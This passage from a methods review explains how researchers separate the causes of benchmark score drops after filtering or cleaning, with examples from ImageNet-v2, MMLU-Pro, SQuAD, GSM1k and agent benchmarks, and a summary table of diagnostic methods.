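They also showed how sensitive scores are to the selection rule. From the same pool of photographs they built two more test sets, one from pictures with an acceptance rate of at least 70% and one from the most accepted pictures in each class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set and by 3.2 on the 70% set, and rose by 2.1 on the set of most accepted pictures. They had checked the labels in all three sets. The 14-point range was larger than the spread among nearly all the neural networks they tested.

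The flaw Engstrom and colleagues found in the matching is regression to the mean, because some of the new pictures had high acceptance rates only by chance, depending on which judges happened to see them.

In their simplified model of the process, the matched set is a mixture. With *n* judges per picture, a share

*n* / (*n* + *k*)

has the acceptance rates of the original ImageNet, and the rest has those of the pool from which the new pictures came. Here *k* depends on how the rates vary in the pool. With *k* = 4, as in their illustration, ten judges give a set that is 71% like the original, and 40 judges give one that is 91% like it. The real data behaved as the model predicts. When they repeated the matching with five judges per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

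They estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remain unexplained. Using the new acceptance rates, from 40 judgments per picture, first reduced the drop to 5.7 points. Rates based on 40 judgments are still noisy, and correcting for that in two different ways gave 4.6 and 3.6 points. The new pictures were harder for models, as Recht and colleagues thought, but most of the extra difficulty came from how those researchers had chosen them.

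Li's data let us estimate how much of the loss in a filter built from models is luck of this kind. BigCodeBench presents each task in two prompt formats. With panels of eight models, members lost about 4 points on the answers the filter had used, but only 1.24 points on their answers to the same tasks in the other format. Across panel sizes, about a third of the penalty carried over to the other format. Most of the penalty therefore came from the particular answers the filter had used, and the rest reflects more lasting differences in which tasks each model tends to fail.

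The filter can also disadvantage models that were not on the panel. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than they did with a more varied panel.

The published MMLU-Pro filter seems to have had a modest effect. Li scored five of the eight models used in the filter on the MMLU questions it kept, using answers from separate runs. They did 1.68 points worse than systems of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b did 5.36 points worse than expected, while Yi-6B did about a point better. Part of the difference may come from the later review of the questions.

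### Filters and newer models

If a filter mainly keeps questions that its own models missed by bad luck, a model not used to build it should lose much less. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. The seven models' average fell from 73.2% to 57.9%. Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the selection, fell from 72.0% to 59.0%. These figures imply that it scored about 95% on the removed questions. They were easy for it too, so most of the drop came from difficulty that the models share.

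Voting on the questions still lowered the filter models' scores somewhat. Huang and colleagues repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time, and scored that model on the resulting set. Llama-3.3-70B got 52.9% of the 1,505 questions chosen without it, compared with 46.9% of the final 1,696. Both figures correspond to about 796 correct answers, because the 191 questions its vote added were ones it had missed and the other six models had all solved. The other five models with reported figures lost between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points from their own votes.

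Lucky guesses remove far fewer questions under a rule that requires every model to solve a question than under B-Clean's, which requires only one. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time, but all three are right only 0.8% of the time. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses an even stricter rule, which removes a question as too easy only if seven models all answer it correctly with high confidence, and puts back a random tenth of those questions.

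The filter, together with steps that remove near-duplicates and questions that all seven models solve from the options alone, cut ARC, a set of school science questions, by 69%. Llama-3-70B's score fell from 93.3% to 81.9%, but the ranking of 29 models barely changed (Kendall's τ was 0.95). Panels of four to six of the seven models removed similar shares of the questions, but not necessarily the same questions.

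However, a filtered set doesn't stay difficult. Huang and colleagues fixed their panel on August 24, 2026, when its members scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the kept questions. By October 14, they had tested 108 models, of which 22 scored above that range and the best reached 91.6%. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, but they were no longer hard for the strongest.

Filters meant to force models to use the image also seem to become less effective over time. MMMU-Pro excluded questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the B-Clean experiment got 45 to 50% of the remaining questions right without images. GPT-4o scored 93% without images on the first version of MicroVQA, so Burgess and colleagues rewrote the questions. The best model they tested on the finished benchmark scored 53% with images. About a year later, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored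 44% and 45% without them. The newer models may have more knowledge of biology, or their training data may have included the published questions.

The SMART researchers plan to refilter their benchmarks periodically, because newer models will find more of the questions easy. Each round will depend on which models vote in it. Li therefore recommends that benchmark makers name those models and the filtering rule, keep each model's answers, and report scores for the filter models and related models separately from the rest.

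## How researchers split a drop into its causes

A drop in scores can have more than one cause. Each method tests for only one or two of them, so researchers usually need several methods to separate them.

### Random subsets of the same size

The cheapest check is to delete as many items at random as the filter deleted, score the model on the rest, and repeat this many times. Random deletion favours neither cues nor easy items, so the spread of the scores shows how far a score can move just because the test is shorter. If a benchmark has *N* items and a model gets a share *p* of them right, its scores on random subsets of *n* items average *p*, with a standard deviation of

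√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

Models A and B from the first made-up example each scored 78% on 1,000 items and 60% on the 400 that the filter kept. On random subsets of 400 items, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points and about 95% of scores would lie between 75% and 81%, so luck can't explain an 18-point drop. Comparing the drop with random subsets gives the same result for both models, even though cues cause all of B's drop and only 3 points of A's.

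*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports that random subsets shifted accuracy by only −0.27 points on average, but single subsets could be much further off. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average absolute error was 7.8 points.

Random subsets are also useful for judging changes in rankings. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, and Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order between the two. That is within the range for random sets of 148 tasks, which typically changed the order of 615 to 975 pairs. The number of changes was also within the random range for two shortened versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

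Filtering a benchmark usually changes its mix of subjects and its difficulty as well as its length, so a stricter comparison uses random subsets that match the kept questions on those features. Li did this for the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept. Among models unrelated to those used for filtering, 113 of 1,191 pairs changed order on the kept questions. Random subsets matched on subject alone produced 6 to 19 changes. Also matching estimated difficulty raised this to 28 to 48, and adding the answer key raised it to 46 to 63. Difficulty and the answer key therefore account for much of the reordering. Most of the remaining changes were among models scoring close to chance.

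Matching on difficulty, like reweighting by difficulty, can hide the artifact effect if the difficulty estimates come from models that use the cue.

The same idea works with groups of models. Li had found that five of the filter models scored 1.68 points lower on the kept MMLU questions than comparable systems. To see whether that was unusual, he repeated the comparison with placebo groups, each made up of five models that had played no part in the filter. None of the 53,130 possible groups showed as large a penalty. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, six filter models had a similar estimated penalty of 1.57 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. But 687 of 5,005 placebo groups, or 14%, had a penalty at least that large. The interval accounted only for chance in which questions were in the test, and the placebo groups showed that models vary by more than that.

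### Placebo edits

Researchers who edit a cue instead of deleting the item face a different problem, because the edit can lower the score by making the text odd or unfamiliar. The remedy is a placebo edit, which changes the text about as much but leaves the cue in place. The estimate is then

effect of the cue = score after the placebo edit − score after the neutralising edit

Without a placebo, researchers can easily credit the wrong cause. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small language model trained only on French. Putting a list of French–English word pairs before English test items seemed to raise its scores on three tests by 5 to 9 points, but part of that gain came from a change in the answer template. With the template held constant, relevant word pairs added 2.33 points and unrelated ones added 2.60, so the content of the list had contributed nothing. *The Machine's Internal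 Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, uses a similar control. It compares passages rewritten to remove suspected cues with passages that were only reworded.

A placebo that is too mild makes the real edit look more important than it is. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) looks for shortcuts in image classifiers using images with extremely high or low classifier scores. Any large edit tends to pull such scores back towards the average (regression to the mean again), so slightly blurring or brightening the image isn't a fair comparison. The paper therefore added placebos that use the same operation as the real edit, such as moving a watermark instead of removing it, or swapping the background for another of the same type. The first round of findings held up against these placebos.

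Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with text in *ChainCheck*, which studies systems that judge whether a set of passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. For example, one passage might name a film's director and a later one might say where that director was born. Replacing the director's name in only the later passage breaks the chain of evidence. Replacing it in both passages is the placebo, because it changes the text but leaves the chain intact.

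One system was a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In the original test, it scored the complete set above the broken one in 97% of pairs. On the 324 pairs with a valid placebo, it scored the edited but intact set above the broken one only 47.5% of the time, no better than chance. It had mostly learned to detect editing. The same language model, asked directly and without special training, scored lowest of the eight main systems on the original test, but it was the only one that responded more to the broken chain than to the editing.

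Even this placebo was unfair, because it changed two passages while the broken version changed one. Han and colleagues then made broken sets with two edited passages. On 122 further pairs, the classifier's preference for the intact set rose from 29.5% to 68%, so a classifier that had seemed insensitive to the chain now seemed somewhat sensitive to it. Many of those pairs share documents, and they don't treat the reversal as general, but it shows that the placebo and the broken version need the same amount of editing before anyone draws a conclusion from comparing them.

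*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs neutralising edits with placebo edits most explicitly. The researchers study the harness (the instructions and control software that surround a model when it works as an agent). They generated 320 accounting tasks, called Syn-Ledger, in which the agent must find two relevant documents among twelve. In the version with cues, the relevant documents tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders, appear early in search results, show the needed record near the top and use a standard table format. Five neutralising edits each break the link between one of these features and relevance. Five placebo edits change details such as line endings, trailing spaces and section labels.

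The initial harness's score on 208 tasks fell from 81.9% to 15.2% when all five cues were neutralised. Both scores cover the same tasks, so the drop isn't a selection effect. But Zhu and colleagues used the placebo edits only to check that the correct answers stayed the same, and report no agent scores on them. Trailing spaces are very unlikely to have caused a 67-point drop. A more serious worry is that the cues also saved the agent work. The agent may open files only six times per task and sees three records each time, so reaching a relevant record further down uses more of that allowance even if the agent ignores every cue. Rerunning both versions with a larger allowance would show how much of the drop came from the extra work.

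Their main analysis partly avoids this by comparing harnesses. One optimised harness beat the initial one by 11.7 points with the cues and by 3.0 points without them, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Both harnesses faced the same extra work, so that work alone is less likely to explain why the gain shrank.

### When one artifact hides another

Testing edits one at a time can miss redundant artifacts. If an SNLI hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "sleeping", a model could label it a contradiction from either word alone. Neutralising one of them might not change the label, and a researcher who tested each separately would conclude that neither mattered.

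Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a case like this in ComtradeBench, where agents have to download trade records, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. On the published leaderboard, two leading models both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The control software handled the difficult steps, and the scoring program checked the form of the submission but not whether its values were correct.

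The researchers tested seven models under every combination of old and new software and old and new scoring. With the old software, all the models tied under both scoring methods, so fixing only the scoring would have suggested that the models were equal. With the new software, which handed the work to the models, the old scoring hid many of their failures. With both changes, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. When causes interact like this, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them, and the combined effect is the one to report.

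### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail items because it can't learn the skill or because its training never required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They start with a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a challenge set, a collection of items designed to expose a weakness. They continue its training briefly on a few challenge items, then score it on other challenge items and on the ordinary test. There are three outcomes to look for:

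- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked such items, and this kind of model can learn them.
- Neither score changes. The model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't repair.
- The score on the ordinary test falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two sets of data conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains an artifact that the other lacks.

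They applied this to five challenge sets made from MultiNLI and one made from the reading test SQuAD, with two models for each:

| Challenge set | How the items differ | Result of the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap almost closed |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap almost closed |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change |
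| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences that compare quantities | Gap closed, ordinary score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Gap partly closed, ordinary score fell |

On the first two sets, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model lost accuracy on these sets because of a gap in its training data. The model also did well on the numerical reasoning set, but it is unlikely that 100 examples taught a 2017 model to reason about quantities. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve over 80% of that set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. In the altered SQuAD passages, the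 misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence.

To apply the method to a cleaned benchmark, a researcher would train the model on some of the kept items and test it on the others. If the gap closes, the model's design can handle the kept items, and wrong answer keys aren't the main cause of the drop, unless the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. The original score may still have been unfair, because the trained model that earned it may have relied on a cue such as "nobody". That cue could have worked in its first training data, and the model could have stopped using it after training on new examples where it led to wrong answers. BERT went from near zero to a perfect score on parts of HANS in this way.

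The second outcome is ambiguous too, because training doesn't help with random labelling errors either. If nearly all the kept items have the same right answer, the result is uninformative, because the model can learn to give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues left out one challenge set because the right answer to every item in it was "contradiction".

### Learning the skill or learning the template

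Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, argue that a model can pass after inoculation by learning patterns specific to the challenge set instead of the skill it is meant to test. The training and test items usually come from the same templates, so any template regularity learned in training also helps on the test. The researchers therefore vary one property at a time between the training and test items.

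One of their two examples is again numerical reasoning. Given the premise that a marriage lasted more than 7 years, for instance, the model has to decide whether it must have lasted more than 2. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 39.8%. After 10,000 training examples of this kind, it seemed to have learned the skill, which by the original method meant that the fault lay in MultiNLI.

The researchers then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on that range and others, using the same sentence templates. It did well on new items within the range but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. Apparently it had memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. This changed the diagnosis from a gap in the data to a weakness in the model.

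The model did better on their other example, the change from "I baked him a cake" to "I baked a cake for him". It handled verbs that weren't in the extra training, but it did well on complex sentences only when it had trained on complex sentences. So inoculation can teach something general, but only testing on items that don't follow the template can show whether it has.

Training on challenge examples can also lower accuracy on the original test. In Rozen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2 points after training on the rephrased sentences and by up to 6.5 after training on numbers. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same trade-off in a task about information in tables, where 100 to 300 extra examples improved accuracy on edited items whose right answer had changed but reduced it on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with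 Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the concern that question-answering models may overfit to artifacts in the challenge set.

Many leading models have closed weights, so outside researchers can't train them further unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Liu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as only one way to inoculate a model and expect there to be others. An obvious substitute is to put some kept items, with their answers, in the prompt. The researcher should also try the same number of ordinary items as a placebo. If only the kept items raise the score on other kept items, the model probably had the skill and needed to see what the test required. A failure to improve is weaker evidence than it would be after fine-tuning, because a few examples in a prompt may not be enough to teach the model anything. Edited items are often the better choice for closed models because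 they require only the model's answers.

### Separating the mix of items from the link to the answers

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky split a fall in performance between two sets of data with a formula. Call the original data *P* and the new data *Q*, and sort the items into types *x*. Let *p(x)* and *q(x)* be the share of each type in the two sets, and *e_P(x)* and *e_Q(x)* the model's error rate on it. The method then constructs a shared distribution *S*, which gives weight only to types that occur in both sets:

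*s(x)* is proportional to *p(x)* × *q(x)* / (*p(x)* + *q(x)*)

The rise in the error rate from *P* to *Q*, which equals the drop in accuracy, is the sum of three terms:

1. the average of *e_P* over *S* minus its average over *P*
2. the average of *e_Q* − *e_P* over *S*
3. the average of *e_Q* over *Q* minus its average over *S*

Terms 1 and 3 measure the effect of a changed mix of inputs. Term 2 measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and right answers, since it compares error rates on the same types of item. Using *S* avoids guessing how the model would do on item types that one of the sets lacks.

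If each item is treated as its own type, any drop from deleting items counts as a change in the test under the formula, even when reliance on a cue caused all of it. The cleaned subset contains no new items, so only the kept items occur in both sets. *S* gives them equal weight, which makes it identical to the cleaned subset, so term 3 is zero. Term 2 is also zero, because each kept item has the same text, answer and model response as before. The whole drop therefore falls under term 1, as a changed mix, for both model A and model B.

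The formula is more informative when the question types are broader. In the earlier example, cleaning reduced a benchmark from 700 history and 300 maths questions to 100 history and 200 maths questions, and the model's score fell from 81% to 60%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on history and from 60% to 50% on maths. The shared distribution is 52% history and 48% maths, so term 1 is 5.3 points, term 2 is 10 points and term 3 is 5.7 points, which add up to the 21-point drop.

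Terms 1 and 3 together attribute the same 11 points to the changed mix of subjects as the earlier reweighting did. The split between the two terms means little, and the paper calls part of it arbitrary. The other 10 points fall under term 2, even though no question has a new answer, because the label "history" doesn't capture whatever made the remaining history questions harder. Adding the cue to the list of features doesn't settle whether it was responsible. If the filter removes every item with the cue, those items have no counterpart in the cleaned subset, and their effect goes back into term 1.

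### Changed class proportions

Cleaning can also change the proportion of each class in a test, and some scores change with it even if the model tells the classes apart as well as before. One such score is F1, which for a fake-news detector combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged. Suppose a detector flags 95% of fake articles and 5% of genuine ones. If half the articles are fake, its F1 is 0.95. If one in five is fake, its error rates on fake and genuine articles stay the same, but a larger share of its flags are wrong, so F1 falls to 0.88.

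Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, separates the effect of changed class proportions from a real loss of ability. The paper uses a popular collection of 21,417 genuine articles from one news agency and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple word-based classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067 when it was trained on some topics and tested on others, but the proportions of fake and genuine articles in the test had also changed. Verma therefore kept all the fake test articles and drew random genuine ones until the proportions matched the original test. Averaged over many draws, F1 was 0.9427. The new proportions, and a decision threshold that no longer suited them, had caused about 13.6 of the 18.4 points lost.

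Verma measured what remained with average precision, which scores how well the classifier ranks fake articles above genuine ones and needs no threshold. It fell by 5.2 points, from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma calls this a genuine loss of discrimination, but average precision also tends to fall when fake articles become rarer, so the changed proportions may explain some of the drop. Computing average precision on the matched draws would show whether they do.

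The same audit shows that a small drop can be as misleading as a large one. Verma removed three obvious giveaways: a subject field that identified the class perfectly, the agency's name (which appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles), and duplicates shared between training and test data. F1 fell by only 1.2 points, but the cleaned collection still did not test truthfulness. Deleting the 1,000 most telling words still left an F1 of 0.926, because the agency's style runs through the whole text. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, the classifiers ranked true and false claims barely better than chance, though part of that failure may be because LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles.

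### Trends across many models

If a new test is simply harder, it should lower the scores of most models in a regular way. Researchers check this by plotting each model's new score against its old one. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the idea into a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = new accuracy − the accuracy that the trend predicts from the old accuracy

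A model on the trend line scores zero on this measure. A model well below the line has lost more than other models of similar ability, so its drop needs an explanation specific to that model. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller and colleagues, found nearly linear trends for many changes of data, but not all.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models that had competed on SQuAD. They split the difference between old and new results into three parts. One comes from years of tuning models to the same test, another from new kinds of text, and the last from the luck of which items are in the new test. To isolate the first, they built a new test from Wikipedia, the source of the original, by nearly the same procedure. Scores differed by only 1.5 points on average, and the later models hadn't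 fallen further behind. Luck was worth about 0.6 points either way. They then used the same procedure on other sources:

| Source of the new test | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The trends were tight, so a model's old score predicted its new one fairly well. A slope above 1 means that better models lost fewer points. From the model scores alone, a reader couldn't tell whether questions about Amazon reviews are harder for everyone. The people tested, who were members of the research team with some practice at the task, lost only 3 points, so the new text was harder mainly for models, and all the models were affected.

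This is the main weakness of the method for studying artifacts. If all the models rely on a cue to a similar degree, they all stay on the line. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 items, 600 of which have a helpful cue. Each model solves some share of all the items by skill, and on the items with the cue it also gets half of the remaining ones right. A filter then removes all 600:

| Share solved by skill | Full benchmark | Cleaned subset | Drop |
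|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| 70% | 79% | 70% | 9 points |
| 90% | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

These points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.43, and every model's effective robustness is zero. The cue causes the entire drop and the kept items are no harder, even though the results look like those of a harder test that strong models handle better. This is plausible because models often learn from similar data. Comparing models with people can help here too.

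Departures from the trend also need careful interpretation. A model that helped choose the kept items will often fall below the line because of the filter, as the previous section described. The full benchmark also includes the kept items, which ties the two scores together, so it is better to plot scores on the kept items against scores on the removed ones. Even then, a departure shows only that a model differs from the others. For example, the two InternVL models swapped places after VSI-Bench was cleaned, but the gap between scores with and without video hardly changed for the model that fell behind, which is weak support for attributing the swap to cues.

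### Newly written tests

Researchers can write new items that are as difficult as the originals, instead of deleting items, and compare the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that the two sets were similar in features such as number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to lose more, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

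The result is reliable only if the new test closely matches the original in difficulty. *GSM-Symbolic* had larger numbers than the problems it copied, and ImageNet-v2 was harder than ImageNet because of a flaw in the matching. Using models to measure difficulty can also mislead, since models that memorized the originals will score lower on the new items even if the two sets are equally hard. Even a well-matched test becomes less useful as models improve. Leading models now solve nearly all GSM8K-style problems, so the difference between their scores on the two sets can no longer reveal much about them.

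A new test also reveals artifacts only if its writers avoid them. Miller and colleagues gave their crowd workers almost the same instructions and pay as SQuAD's, so the workers probably fell into similar habits. The small difference in scores on the new Wikipedia test is good evidence that models hadn't adapted to the particular questions in the old one. It is almost no evidence about whether they relied on cues, because the same cues would work on both tests. New items can detect an artifact only if they match the old ones in difficulty but differ in the suspected cue. The TruthfulQA-style pairs with reversed phrasing are meant to meet this condition.

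The table lists what each method can rule out when its result is clear, and what it requires of the model.

| Method | What it can rule out | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of the same size | A shorter test as the whole cause of the drop | Its answers to each item |
| Placebo edits | The act of editing as the whole cause | Ability to run it on new text |
| Inoculation | Kept items that this kind of model can't learn | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
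| Decomposition with a shared distribution | A changed mix of the recorded features as the whole cause | Its answers to each item |
| Matching class proportions | Changed shares of right answers as the whole cause | Its answers, plus its scores for average precision |
| Trend across models | A change that affects all models alike as the cause of one model's extra loss | Overall scores, but for many models |
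| Newly written test of equal difficulty | Memory of particular items as the source of the original score | Ability to run it on new items |
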